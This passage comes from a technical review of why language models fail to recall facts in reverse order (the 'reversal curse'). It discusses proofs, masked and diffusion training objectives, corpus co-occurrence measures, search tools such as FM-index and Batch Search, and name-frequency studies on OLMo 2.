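Ma and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.3) that a model trained only on forward facts gives every possible wife the same score when the cue is a husband, because the block of weights that should hold the reverse links is zero. This is the same storage asymmetry as in the earlier proof, even though their model already represents the relations as inverses.

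They then add an "identity bridge", a set of sentences that link each name only to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice." These sentences contain no information about marriages, but Theorem 3.4 shows that with them in the training set, the correct wife scores higher than any other name.

A small calculation shows why. Take one couple, Alice and Bob, and leave aside the terms that all couples share. Four weights matter: Alice to Alice (f), Alice to Bob (l), Bob to Alice (g) and Bob to Bob (m). The nuclear norm of this two-by-two matrix is

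√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|).

Forward training requires l to be at least 1. With f and m at zero, the norm is 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g, the reverse link, is zero. The identity sentences also require f and m to be at least 1. With f, l and m all at 1, raising g from 0 to 1 lowers the norm from √5 (about 2.24) to 2, because four equal weights need only one shared pattern, in which either spouse points to both.

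Ma and colleagues tested the remedy on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small pretrained model, with 100 randomly matched couples. Reverse accuracy was around zero after forward-only training and about 50% with the bridge. The results were similar for parents and children.

No added sentence mentioned Bob before Alice, so the exposure count n(Bob→Alice) was zero in both conditions. The remedy therefore contradicts the strict form of the co-occurrence account, under which reverse recall requires text in the reverse order. But it doesn't show that forward-only training had already stored the reverse link. According to the theory, the extra sentences change what the model stores in its weights during training.

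The remedy is also fragile. In the pretrained model, "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work, but sentences of the form "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" did, and the best result needed six copies of each forward fact. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but about 10% for names of three tokens. The main experiments used the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) that gave the highest reverse accuracy, so the reported accuracy is probably a little high.

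### One distribution, many factorizations

Both proofs take left-to-right prediction for granted. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace the problem to that choice. A factorization writes the probability of a whole text as a product of conditional probabilities. For two tokens there are two ways to do it:

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) · p(x₁ | x₂).

The probability of a text of D tokens can be written as a product of conditional probabilities in D! orders, and under the true distribution all the products are equal. A left-to-right model learns the conditional probabilities for only one order, so it can be optimal in that order and poor in the rest. Kitouni and colleagues call this the factorization curse and treat the reversal curse as one case of it.

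Their view explains why Golovneva and colleagues' models could not give full names after training on text reversed word by word. It also explains why training a model to fill in a small, fixed share of hidden tokens isn't enough. This seldom hides a whole name, so the model can often complete the name from the part left visible.

Kitouni and colleagues train a model to predict any part of a text from any other part by masking a random share of each text, from none to all of it. On artificial pairs of keys and values, ordinary training gave 100% accuracy forward and 0% in reverse, while random-rate masking gave 100% in both directions. Masking at a fixed rate gave 21% forward and 22% in reverse.

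Random-rate masking also helped with invented biographies. A model trained with it produced 68% of full names from birth dates alone, a task on which reversed training text had failed. This version had only 10,000 people, a tenth as many as before, so fewer of them would have shared a birth date. Reverse accuracy kept rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100%, which suggests that the reverse direction is still harder to learn with this method.

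A model could pass such tests by assuming that every relation runs both ways. To check for this, the researchers trained models on chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C, then asked what B leads to and what leads to B. A model trained with random-rate masking answered both questions correctly every time. A left-to-right model trained on copies with the entities reversed, but not marked as reversed, confused the two directions in 44% of cases.

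### The same text with a different objective

The objective defines what the model is trained to predict. The most direct test of whether order in the corpus fully explains the reversal curse is to change the objective while keeping the text fixed.

In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, researchers fine-tuned GLM models on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, using the two objectives GLM supports, ordinary next-token prediction and blank infilling. In blank infilling, the model predicts missing words from the text on both sides of the gap. If "Daphne Barrington" is hidden at the start of a sentence about her film, the model has to predict her name from the description that follows it.

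The same researchers adapted this idea to Llama, in which each token normally attends only to the text before it. Their method, BICO, lets tokens attend in both directions during fine-tuning. At test time the model processes text left to right again, so any gain in reverse recall must come from how fine-tuning changed the weights.

Kitouni and colleagues made a similar comparison on natural text with WikiReversal, a test built from Wikipedia passages with labeled entities and relations. They kept only facts whose first entity appears before the second in the passage, and only relations with at least 500 examples. They also removed ambiguous questions so that each remaining question had a single answer.

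| Model | Training text | Objective | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Invented celebrities, name first | Next token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Same | Blank infilling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | Same | Next token | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | Same | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| 100 million parameters, from scratch | WikiReversal | Next token | 14% | 4.3% |
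| 100 million parameters, from scratch | WikiReversal | Random-rate masking | 11% | 7.9% |

The GLM result is the clearest because the reverse score rose from zero to 88% with the same model and the same sentences. The reverse score is higher than the forward score because, as before, names are easier to match exactly than descriptions.

The gain on WikiReversal was much smaller and came with lower forward accuracy. Kitouni and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained Mistral 7B on the same passages with next-token prediction. It reached 21% on forward questions and 5.2% on reverse ones, and the reverse score was about the same when fine-tuning began. They suggest that its pretraining text may have stated some of these facts in the other order. If so, the forward passages added almost nothing to reverse recall.

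Training a model to fill a gap using the text on both sides doesn't always help it recall facts in reverse. When the celebrity sentences put the description first, neither blank infilling nor BICO fixed recall of the description from the name. BICO raised the probability of the correct description but made no significant difference to exact matches. The researchers suspect that the models had learned in pretraining that a name can have many descriptions, which left no basis for favoring this one.

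### Why masking carries over to reverse questions

The explanation from training objectives has a gap. A masked model learns to fill in "[blank] is B", where A comes first, but the reverse question is "B is [blank]", where A comes last. Jeon and colleagues point out that training on the first doesn't by itself guarantee success at the second.

They study masked diffusion models, which learn to restore randomly hidden tokens. In a one-layer version, the support that B gives to A is a weight for the pair (the counterpart of W[Pfeiffer, Cruise] in the table above) multiplied by the masked token's attention to B, which depends on the positions of the two tokens.

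The weight doesn't depend on position if the network uses relative position encodings, which let distance affect attention but not the information it retrieves. Training the network to restore "Cruise" in "[blank], Pfeiffer" therefore raises the same weight it would use to fill in "Cruise" in "Pfeiffer, [blank]". In the four-name model with all its attention on Pfeiffer, one such training step would set W[Pfeiffer, Cruise] to 0.75, while next-token prediction on the same two words would leave it at zero.

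Jeon and colleagues prove that a small forward training step on the shared weights lowers the reverse loss. They also show that attention in the two arrangements should tend to rise and fall together. But their proof for RoPE, a widely used relative position encoding, assumes a statistical pattern in the network's vectors that real models may not follow.

In experiments, one-layer masked diffusion models trained only on forward sequences answered 34% to 56% of reverse questions, depending on sequence length. Comparable left-to-right models answered 0%, though both types answered about 97% or more of the forward questions.

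Changing only the position encoding had a large effect on reverse accuracy. On ten-token sequences, accuracy was 11.5% with absolute encodings, which mix position into the retrieved information. With relative encodings, it was 43.1% for RoPE and 99.8% for ALiBi, which adjusts attention scores by distance. RoPE and ALiBi both keep the pair's weight independent of position, so their difference in accuracy probably comes from whether attention reaches B. If so, many of the RoPE model's errors were retrieval failures.

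The evidence from larger diffusion models is mixed. When Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on forward facts about parents and children, the probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily but remained below that of the forward answer. *DiffER* reports a larger gap. After training on 1,513 sentences of the form "A's parent is B", LLaDA-8B correctly answered 92% of questions in the trained wording, 46.7% of the form "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% of the form "Whose parent is B?"

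Order can't be the only cause of that shortfall, because the model also scored 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which gives A and asks for B, as the training text did. About 27% of the errors involved broken names, because the model fills in a name one piece at a time. Masked diffusion weakens the reversal curse, but the models' accuracy still depends heavily on how the question is worded and how long the answer is.

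### How far the proofs reach

The proofs give the co-occurrence account a mechanism, because they derive storage asymmetry from one-way text and the next-token loss.

Large pretrained networks may not work the same way. They were trained on many relations in both orders, the names they process span several tokens, and information passes through dozens of layers before it affects an answer. Zhu and colleagues leave multi-token names and multi-layer networks to future theoretical work. Fine-tuning experiments show that large models also fail to recall new facts in the reverse order, but the cause may be different.

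The identity bridge is another reason for caution, because if a few uninformative sentences can create a reverse link in a small model, ordinary text might sometimes do the same. A similar effect might explain the partial reversal that Lampinen and colleagues saw when facts belonged to a larger set of related facts, but that is a guess.

Corpus counts alone also can't fully explain the curse, because GLM failed or succeeded on the same sentences depending on the training objective. Reverse recall depends on how often training makes the model predict A from B. Under next-token prediction, that is roughly how often A follows B, while under blank infilling a sentence in either order can train the model to make this prediction. Counts of order may still explain why one left-to-right model recalls some facts in reverse and not others, because the objective is the same for every fact.

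The proofs for left-to-right models can't settle the choice between storage and retrieval either. A table like W can hold the fact that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother only as a single number in Cruise's row, so there is no other representation for a prompt with Pfeiffer's name to fail to retrieve. A deep network might build a richer representation from the same sentence, and retrieval asymmetry is a claim about networks of that kind.

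## How the order of two names is counted in natural text

Testing the co-occurrence account on pretrained models requires a way to count order in text that nobody wrote for an experiment.

The simplest measure is an ordered count within a window. A researcher chooses a unit of text, such as a document or a stretch of 50 words, finds every unit that contains both names, and notes which name comes first.

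Suppose a corpus has a billion passages, none of which contains the same name twice. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A celebrity appears in 1,000,000 passages and the celebrity's parent in 500. Both appear in 400 passages, with the celebrity first in 350 and the parent first in 50. The exposure count is then 350 for naming the parent when given the celebrity, and 50 for naming the celebrity when given the parent.

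### Measures of association

The conditional probability is the ordered count divided by the number of passages that contain the cue. The parent's name follows the celebrity's in 350 of the 1,000,000 passages that contain the celebrity's name, or 0.035%. The celebrity's name follows the parent's in 50 of the 500 passages that contain the parent's name, or 10%.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two names share a passage with how often they would do so by chance:

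PMI = log₂ [ p(A, B) / (p(A) · p(B)) ].

By chance, the celebrity and the parent would appear together in 0.5 passages on average. They actually appear together in 400, which is 800 times as many, so their PMI is log₂ 800, or about 9.6 bits. Swapping A and B leaves the formula unchanged, so PMI does not capture order. A researcher could calculate it separately for each order, but the denominator would be the same both times, so the comparison would again depend only on the two counts, 350 and 50.

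Gries (2013), in *50-something years of work on collocations*, recommends a directional measure called delta-P, which comes from research on associative learning. It is the probability of an outcome when the cue is present minus its probability when the cue is absent. If we count passages regardless of which name comes first, the parent appears in 0.04% of the passages that mention the celebrity and in 0.00001% of the rest, so delta-P is about 0.04%. The celebrity appears in 80% of the passages that mention the parent and in 0.1% of the rest, so delta-P in that direction is 79.9%. The subtraction makes little difference here because most passages contain neither name. It matters more for a word like "the", which is likely to appear with or without the cue.

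| Measure | From celebrity to parent | From parent to celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure count | 350 | 50 |
| Conditional probability, answer after cue | 0.035% | 10% |
| Conditional probability, either order | 0.04% | 80% |
| Delta-P, either order | 0.04% | 79.9% |
| PMI | 9.6 bits | 9.6 bits |

### Two versions of the co-occurrence account

Measured by exposure counts, the celebrity's name is the better cue by seven to one, but measured by conditional probability, the parent's name is better by almost 300 to one. The directional co-occurrence account therefore has at least two versions. In the exposure version, recall depends on how many times the model had to predict the answer from the cue. In the share version, it depends on the fraction of the cue's appearances that are followed by the answer.

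The share version has some theoretical support, because a model that fully minimises its next-token loss reproduces the conditional frequencies of its training text. If Cruise followed Pfeiffer in a tenth of the passages that began with her name, a table like W would eventually give him a probability of 10%, whether there were 50 such passages or 50 million. The exposure version concerns how close training gets to that point. Fifty passages scattered through a billion may barely change the weights.

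GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer when asked who Tom Cruise's mother is, but could not name Cruise when asked who Pfeiffer's son is. If its training text resembled the invented corpus, the exposure version predicts this result and plain conditional probability predicts the opposite.

Plain conditional probability is a rather unfair form of the share version, though, because a question gives the model a relation as well as a name. Most of the million passages about the celebrity are presumably about films, and these don't count against the parent's name as an answer to a question about his mother. Suppose 500 passages mention the celebrity and then his mother, and 350 of these then name her. The share is now 70% instead of 0.035%. If 80 of the parent's passages then mention a son and 50 of these name him, the share in that direction is about 63%. The two directions are similar when the relation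 is included, which counts of the two names alone would not show.

A better test of the two versions would hold the exposure count fixed and vary how common the cue is. Suppose two parents' names each come before their child's in 50 passages, but one parent appears in 500 passages overall and the other in 50,000. Plain conditional probability is 10% for the rarer name and 0.1% for the more common one, so the share version predicts much better recall from the rarer name, while the exposure version predicts no difference. Showing that recall improves with more parent-first passages wouldn't distinguish the two versions, because those passages raise the count and usually the share as well.

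### Direction of prediction and direction of text

Corpus linguists usually call a measure of association directional if it separates the probability of the second word given the first from the probability of the first given the second, which is different from counting how often each comes first. Gries argues that most measures combine these two very different probabilities, and gives the example of "in spite of". The word "of" almost always follows "in spite", but few uses of "of" come after "in spite".

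Such lopsided pairs are common. Gries calculated delta-P in both directions for 262 two-word units, such as "of course", in the spoken part of the British National Corpus. For 68 of them, the two values, which can each range from −1 to 1, differed by at least 0.5.

Both values for "of course" come from text with the words in the same order. One measures how well "of" predicts the next word, and the other measures how well "course" predicts the word before it, which a left-to-right model never has to do. So a measure can be directional in this sense without showing which order is more common.

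Human word associations are also asymmetric. People who hear "stork" often respond with "baby", but "baby" seldom prompts "stork". Michelbacher, Evert and Schütze (2007), in *Asymmetric Association Measures*, tried to predict such differences from text. According to Gries, they calculated conditional probabilities for adjectives and nouns within a window of ten words in the British National Corpus, and compared them with a large set of human responses. The probabilities were fairly good at identifying one-sided associations but much worse at identifying mutual ones. A classifier based on them did better than chance but was wrong 39% of the time.

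They also tried ranking each word among all the partners of the other word, which gave an error rate of 41%. The rankings did better in *Asymmetry in Corpus-Derived and Human Word Associations* (Michelbacher, Evert and Schütze, 2011), which included a new experiment with human subjects. Gries reports that the rankings gave the right direction for about 80% of 61 word pairs, though the best ranking measure did no better than conditional probability.

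This moderately supports something like the share version in people, for whom a rare word can be a good cue for a common one. Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name should then be an excellent cue for Tom Cruise, but it was not for GPT-4. The comparison is loose because saying the first word that comes to mind is a different task from recalling who someone's son is.

### Whether text is harder to predict backwards

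Text can be equally predictable in both directions even when two conditional probabilities differ greatly. In the invented corpus, ignoring order, the celebrity's name has a probability of 0.1%, and the parent's name then has a probability of 0.04%. Starting with the parent, the probabilities are 0.00005% and 80%. Both products are 400 in a billion. The parent's name is a good cue because it is rare, but its rarity also makes it harder to predict when it comes first, by the same factor.

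The same rule holds for texts of any length, so a perfect model would predict text equally well forwards or backwards. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, tested whether real models do by training pairs of identical models on the same web text, one to predict the next token and the other the previous one.

For models with 405 million parameters and a context of 256 tokens, the forward loss in English was 2.880 nats per token and the backward loss was 2.902, a difference of 0.76%. In French the losses were 2.788 and 2.862, a difference of 2.65%. On average, the backward model gave the correct token about 2% less probability than the forward model in English and about 7% less in French.

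The gap was small, but it had the same direction in all eight languages of the main experiments and in two older kinds of network, provided the models were large enough. The smallest English model, with about 5 million parameters, did slightly better backwards. The gap widened with model size. It also widened as the context grew from 16 to 512 tokens, which suggests that it comes from connections between distant parts of a text. Papadopoulos and colleagues ruled out the tokenizer as the cause by building a new one from text with its characters reversed.

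Their explanation is that some computations are easy in one direction and hard in the other. They illustrated it with strings that give two prime numbers followed by their product. A perfect model would have a loss of 17.64 nats per string in either direction. The forward model, which had to multiply, reached 22.2 nats, while the backward model, which had to factor, reached 30.2. More speculatively, they suggest that natural languages may evolve to favour forward prediction because speakers must teach them to people who also predict forwards.

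A difference of 1% to 3% in average loss is far too small to explain the collapse in accuracy in the controlled experiments. The average covers every token, so it could hide a larger difference for names. But the backward models were also trained to predict earlier names from later ones, which forward models are not. A backward model trained on the invented corpus would learn to predict the celebrity from the parent in the 350 passages that name the celebrity first. If it answered the usual reverse questions well, that would be further evidence that the order in which a model sees the names in training matters more than any inherent difficulty.

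### Aliases, pronouns and unrelated mentions

Real text seldom uses one fixed name for each person. Tom Cruise may also appear as "Cruise" or "Tom", and a search for "Cruise" also finds cruise ships and cruise missiles. He et al. considered using software that recognises names in context, but in early trials it was either too imprecise or too slow for a corpus of 11 terabytes. They instead searched for every English alias that a public database lists for each person or place and added up the matches. This method misses unlisted nicknames and counts namesakes as the same person.

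Pronouns cause a different problem. A biography might name Tom Cruise at the top and then say, several paragraphs later, that "his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer" attended a premiere. A 50-word window would miss this pair, while a whole-document window would include it along with many accidental pairs. It's also unclear how much such a sentence teaches a model about the name "Tom Cruise", since the nearest reference to him is "his".

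A passage can also contain both names without stating how they are related. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) use the presence of both names as a proxy for a statement of the fact, and cite Elsahar and colleagues (2018) as finding this quite accurate. Merullo, Smith and colleagues are less confident in the proxy for everyday knowledge, because a model could learn what historians do, for instance, from many passages that never pair the word "historian" with the phrase "researching history".

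A stand-in can be accurate overall but inaccurate for the rarer order. If 30 of the 50 parent-first passages in the invented corpus were guest lists, only 20 would state the fact in that order. Finding 30 guest lists among the 350 celebrity-first passages would hardly change that count. Reverse counts are usually smaller, so they need more careful checking.

### Repeated mentions

Long documents repeat names, so both orders appear in the same text. In "A is B. A is also C," A comes both before and after B. One might conclude that natural text is rarely one-directional, and that training on it should therefore give a model many examples of the reverse order.

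The counting rule affects how much practice a text appears to provide in each direction, and can change which direction appears more common. Imagine an article that mentions a celebrity 60 times and his mother once, after the tenth mention of his name. Counting every pair of mentions gives 10 pairs with the celebrity first and 50 with his mother first. Counting only the first mention of each name gives one passage with the celebrity first and none with his mother first.

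Allen-Zhu and Li's results on biographies favour the stricter rule, because repeating a name after a fact didn't help their models recall the name from that fact.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, argue that repetition can nevertheless help a model get back to earlier text, an effect they call a self-referencing causal cycle. They trained a tiny transformer, with about 90,000 parameters, on 100 sequences of four numbers such as 79, 155, 264, 79. When they gave the model 264, it produced 79 and then 155 with perfect accuracy, even though 155 had always come before 264. Each step follows the trained order, since 79 comes after 264 at the end of the sequence and 155 comes after 79 at the beginning.

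Ordered counts would miss this route. The training text never has 155 after 264, so the exposure count for that pair is zero, yet the model gets from 264 to 155 through the repeated number. The route also worked when the connecting number appeared in separate sequences, and when up to 64 other tokens stood between the starting number and the repeated one, provided the network was wide enough.

It is less clear how often this happens outside these sequences. When a repeated number had several possible continuations, the model chose among them at random, so its accuracy was 50% with two options and 25% with four. The route failed completely when another training sequence had the same starting and repeated numbers but continued differently, because the model followed that sequence instead. In ordinary text, a celebrity's name has thousands of continuations, and only a few lead to his mother's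 name.

The results also seem to conflict with those from the biographies. In both cases the model could have copied the repeated item from earlier in the sequence, but only the tiny transformer learned to produce it from what came immediately before. Perhaps biographies of 100,000 people lead a model to learn a general rule for repeating the name at the top, while a model trained on 100 short sequences can memorise each step. If so, large corpora are probably more like the biographies.

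Nwadike and colleagues looked for natural examples in the web pages of 50 famous texts. The phrase "Star-Spangled Banner" appears 73 times in the Wikipedia article on the American national anthem. GPT-4 could give the line after a particular line of the anthem but not the line before it. When the researchers instead asked models to recall the lines surrounding a given line and then pick out the preceding one, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B succeeded with every text.

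This shows that a model can reach earlier text by reciting a passage that contains it. It doesn't show that repeated phrases make this possible, because a model that recognises the anthem could recite it from the beginning. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge that linking a particular answer to particular repeated phrases would need further study of the network's internals, and that the training data of large models is often partly or entirely closed.

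### Tools for searching a corpus

Even a good definition is impractical if the search takes months. He and colleagues used 64 processors to search for 100 names in Dolma, the open corpus used to train the OLMo models. Scanning the text with the standard program grep took 20 hours. Searching an FM-index, a compressed, searchable version of the text, took 20 minutes, and the index occupied 4 terabytes compared with 11 for the original text.

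An FM-index gives the exact number of times a string occurs and the location of each occurrence. He et al. used it to count single names, but a researcher could find the order of two names by comparing their locations. This takes a lot of computation for famous people, whose names may occur millions of times. A Bloom filter is faster still, but it can only test whether a string is present.

Infini-gram is a search tool that counts exact token sequences of any length, using a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the corpus. Searching for a full phrase such as "Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer" specifies both the order of the names and the relation between them. However, it misses every other wording of the same fact, so the counts include few false matches but are probably much too low.

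WIMBD, short for "What's in My Big Data?", has indexes of several open corpora, including Dolma and the Pile. It counts how many documents contain a term or a pair of terms. But training software splits documents into fixed-length sequences, so two names in the same document may never appear together in the model's context.

Merullo and colleagues therefore wrote Batch Search, a tool that reconstructs the sequences on which OLMo was trained. It searched about two trillion tokens for about 10,000 terms in roughly a day on 900 processors. Because it follows the order of training, it can also count how often terms appeared in the data used up to any given checkpoint. It needs a full record of the training batches, which they had for OLMo but not for GPT-J, so they used WIMBD for GPT-J.

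| Tool | What it counts | Order of two names |
|---|---|---|
| FM-index | Exact strings, with locations | Found by comparing locations |
| Infini-gram | Exact token sequences | Fixed within a searched phrase |
| WIMBD | Terms and pairs of terms in a document | Absent from the pair counts |
| Batch Search | Terms and pairs of terms in a training sequence | Found from recorded positions |

When order is ignored, counting the documents that contain both terms is a good substitute for counting the training sequences that do. Merullo and colleagues plotted Batch Search's sequence counts against WIMBD's document counts and found a correlation of 0.99. The best-fit line had a slope of 0.94 because document counts slightly overstate how often two terms occur together.

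The agreement may be worse for ordered counts. Suppose a document names the celebrity, then the parent, then the celebrity again. A count based on first mentions in whole documents would record only that the celebrity comes before the parent. But if training software cuts the document just before the parent's name, the next sequence starts with the parent, and the model has to predict the celebrity's name with no earlier copy of it in its context. The whole-document count would miss this reverse exposure. Batch Search records the position of every term, so it could find such cases, but the counts that Merullo and colleagues published ignore order.

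## What corpus studies have found

Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the mothers and fathers of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of celebrity and parent. When they asked GPT-4 to name a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Mary Lee Pfeiffer was one of the many parents whose famous child it could not name. GPT-3.5 and the Llama-1 models also did much better at naming the parent than the child.

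The two percentages for GPT-4 come from different sets of questions. The 79% appears to be a share of 2,000 questions, two for each celebrity. The 33% is a share of the 1,573 pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction, so its forward score on those pairs is 100%. Choosing pairs this way exaggerates the gap, because it leaves out any pair that GPT-4 could recall only in reverse. But it can't explain the whole gap, because even if GPT-4 could have answered the reverse question for all of the roughly 430 excluded pairs, its reverse score would have been about 47%.

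Berglund and colleagues could only guess at the order of the names in GPT-4's training text, but when a model's training data is open, researchers can search it for a cause of the reversal curse.

### How often a fact appears

The simplest measure is how often a fact appears. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) studied the difficulty that models have with rarely mentioned facts. They located every mention of each entity in the public pretraining data of GPT-J and BLOOM. Berglund and colleagues suggested using the same information to find facts that the training text states in only one direction.

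In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked how the effect of frequency changed during training. They tested copies of OLMo-7B saved at different stages of training on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. A typical question is where France's capital is. For each fact, they counted the Dolma documents containing both the subject and the object (here, France and Paris) in either order.

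The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of correct recall was weak after 41 billion tokens of training. It had reached 0.95 by 125 billion tokens and was 0.93 after 1.7 trillion.

Recall of individual facts is less predictable than these correlations suggest. A model either recalls a given fact or doesn't, so the correlations presumably describe averages over groups of facts with similar counts. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict recall of individual facts by choosing a cutoff for each language and predicting success for every fact above it. The best cutoff for English, 108 documents, gave the right prediction for 82% of facts. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate.

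In English, only seven of the errors were facts that the model recalled despite a low count. The other 200 or so were facts that the model got wrong even though they were counted in at least 108 documents. Some of those documents may have stated the fact in an unhelpful order, or mentioned both names without stating the fact, but a count that ignores order can't distinguish these cases.

In Greek, Arabic and the other languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, almost all the errors were instead facts that the model recalled despite their low counts. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these successes to transfer from English text, where the same fact was common. They found that this transfer was limited and occurred largely in relations that involve named entities. Still, a researcher who counts passages in only one language could miss some of the text from which a model learned a fact.

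Merullo and colleagues found that frequency also correlates with how models represent relations internally. For some relations, a single linear transformation (multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant) approximately turns a model's representation of a subject, such as France, into its representation of the object, Paris. In OLMo-7B and GPT-J, these transformations formed consistently for relations whose subjects and objects often appeared together, and sometimes for others. This correlation held at every stage of pretraining.

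Co-occurrence in either order can't explain the celebrity results by itself. The number of documents that mention both Tom Cruise and Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the same whichever one the question names. If recall depended only on this number, GPT-4 would do equally well in both directions. The gap must come from something that differs between the directions, such as the order of the names in the text or how common the name in the question is.

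### Frequent names and rare names

He and colleagues studied how common the names are, using facts about four symmetric relations (marriages, siblings, shared borders and twin towns) from Wikidata5M, a subset of the database Wikidata. They used their counts of names in Dolma to find facts that link a name with at least 100,000 mentions to a rarer one. Only about 5% of the English names in the database have that many mentions, and about two-thirds have fewer than 1,000.

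He and colleagues compared how often entities appear in Wikidata with how often their names appear in Dolma, and found a correlation of only 0.29 on a logarithmic scale. Popularity in Wikidata would therefore have been a poor substitute for counting mentions in Dolma.

The researchers then tested OLMo 2 on each fact in both orders, using yes-or-no questions and true-or-false statements. They tried up to six aliases for each name, so a sentence could have up to 36 versions. They counted a fact as recognised if the model answered "yes" or "true" to any version. The table gives the share of facts that the 32-billion-parameter model recognised in question form.

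| Relation | Mentions of the rarer name | Frequent name first | Rarer name first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | Under 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Married | 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| Married | 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |
| Siblings | Under 1,000 | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Siblings | 1,000 to 10,000 | 84.4% | 79.6% |
| Siblings | 10,000 to 100,000 | 84.3% | 83.6% |
| Twin towns | Under 1,000 | 17.6% | 11.0% |
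| Twin towns | 1,000 to 10,000 | 21.9% | 11.3% |
| Twin towns | 10,000 to 100,000 | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Shared border | Under 1,000 | 14.7% | 14.1% |
| Shared border | 1,000 to 10,000 | 41.3% | 38.5% |
| Shared border | 10,000 to 100,000 | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The model accepted more facts with the frequent name first in every row. He and colleagues checked the differences with McNemar's test, which ignores facts that the model accepts in both orders or in neither. If the model accepts N₁ facts only with the frequent name first, and N₂ facts only with the rarer name first, the test statistic is

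χ² = (N₁ − N₂)² / (N₁ + N₂).

For the 1,005 married couples in the first row, the percentages imply that N₁ exceeds N₂ by 261. This makes χ² at least 80, whatever the exact values of N₁ and N₂. A χ² of 10.8 would be enough for a p-value below 0.001, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the largest gaps. The differences were not significant for siblings in the most common group or for borders in the rarest.

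Among married couples, the gap narrowed from 26 percentage points to 18 and then 9 as the rarer name became more common. Among siblings, it narrowed from 11 points to 5 and then less than 1. The gap did not narrow steadily for twin towns and borders.

The table covers facts that the database lists with the frequent name first. He and colleagues also tested facts that it lists with the rarer name first, and the model again did better with the frequent name first. Among the married couples with the rarest names, it accepted 66.4% with the frequent name first and 42.1% in the database's order. So the model doesn't simply do better with the database's order.

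This may not be an independent confirmation, though. He and colleagues say the two sets of facts don't overlap, because the database usually records a symmetric fact in only one direction. But the sets are almost the same size in every frequency band. For the siblings with the rarest names, they contain 1,707 and 1,711 pairs, and the acceptance rates with the frequent name first are 78.6% and 78.1%. These matches would be quite a coincidence if the facts were different, so the database may have recorded many of them both ways.

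When both names had at least 100,000 mentions, the two orders gave nearly identical results. This comparison isn't a good test of whether the asymmetry vanishes for frequent names. It compares the database's order with the reverse order, and when both names are frequent, the database's order is a poor guide to which name usually comes first in text. If the model strongly preferred one order for half of the couples and the opposite order for the other half, N₁ and N₂ would be equal, and McNemar's test would show no difference. The narrowing gap for couples and siblings is better evidence that the asymmetry fades as the rarer name becomes more common.

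### Whether word order explains the effect of frequency

He and colleagues counted how often each name appears, but not how often one name comes before another, such as Diego Maradona's before his brother Raul's. They conjecture that frequent names tend to be the subjects of sentences. Since subjects usually come before objects, a left-to-right model would then train mostly on sentences with the frequent name first. If so, the co-occurrence account would explain their results, but they report no counts of subjects or word order that would confirm the conjecture.

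*Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025), a summary from Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, states the cause more confidently. It quotes Yuan He, who led the study, attributing the inconsistency to the distribution of the pretraining data. The study shows that the inconsistency varies with name frequency, which is one feature of that distribution. However, a rare name may be a poor cue simply because it appeared so rarely in training, whatever the word order of the sentences that contain it.

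The results for borders suggest a way to separate order from frequency. He et al. also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose training data is not public. On marriages and siblings, both resembled OLMo 2. On borders with the rarest places, both did better with the rare name first. Llama accepted 46.0% of these facts with the rare name first and 41.2% with it second when they were phrased as questions. Qwen accepted 28.1% and 21.9%, respectively, when they were phrased as statements.

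If frequency alone decided which order a model prefers, border facts should show the same pattern as marriage facts. Word order in the training text could explain why they don't, since an article about a village is likely to name the village before its larger neighbours. This is only a guess, and outsiders can't check it for Llama or Qwen. They could check the corresponding prediction for OLMo 2, which had almost no preference on border facts. If the co-occurrence account is right, the rare place should come first in Dolma about as often as the frequent one.

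The results also help distinguish between the two versions of the co-occurrence account. Raul Maradona's name probably appears mostly in text about Diego, so plain conditional probability would make Raul the better cue. But the model rejected the sentence that started with Raul. If a model's judgements about sentences follow the same rules as its recall, this favours the exposure version, in which the number of passages in each order matters. The two may follow different rules, because other experiments seem to find that recognition still works when recall fails.

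The test also used only true sentences, so a model that is generally readier to accept sentences beginning with a famous name would produce the same pattern without knowing anything about the particular pair. Acceptance certainly depended on more than knowledge. Of the twin-town facts with the rarest names, Qwen accepted 39.3% as questions and 83.4% as statements, with the frequent name first in both cases. Testing false sentences in both orders, such as ones that name a stranger as Diego Maradona's brother, would show how much of the gap comes from a general bias. He and colleagues report no such control.

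### Tracing an answer back to its training text

Counting co-occurrences gives equal weight to every passage with the names in the right order. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) instead estimated how much individual passages contribute to a model's answer.

Influence functions estimate how the probability of an answer would change if the training set contained an extra copy of a passage. Retraining the model for each passage would be far too expensive, so the estimate uses gradients at the end of training:

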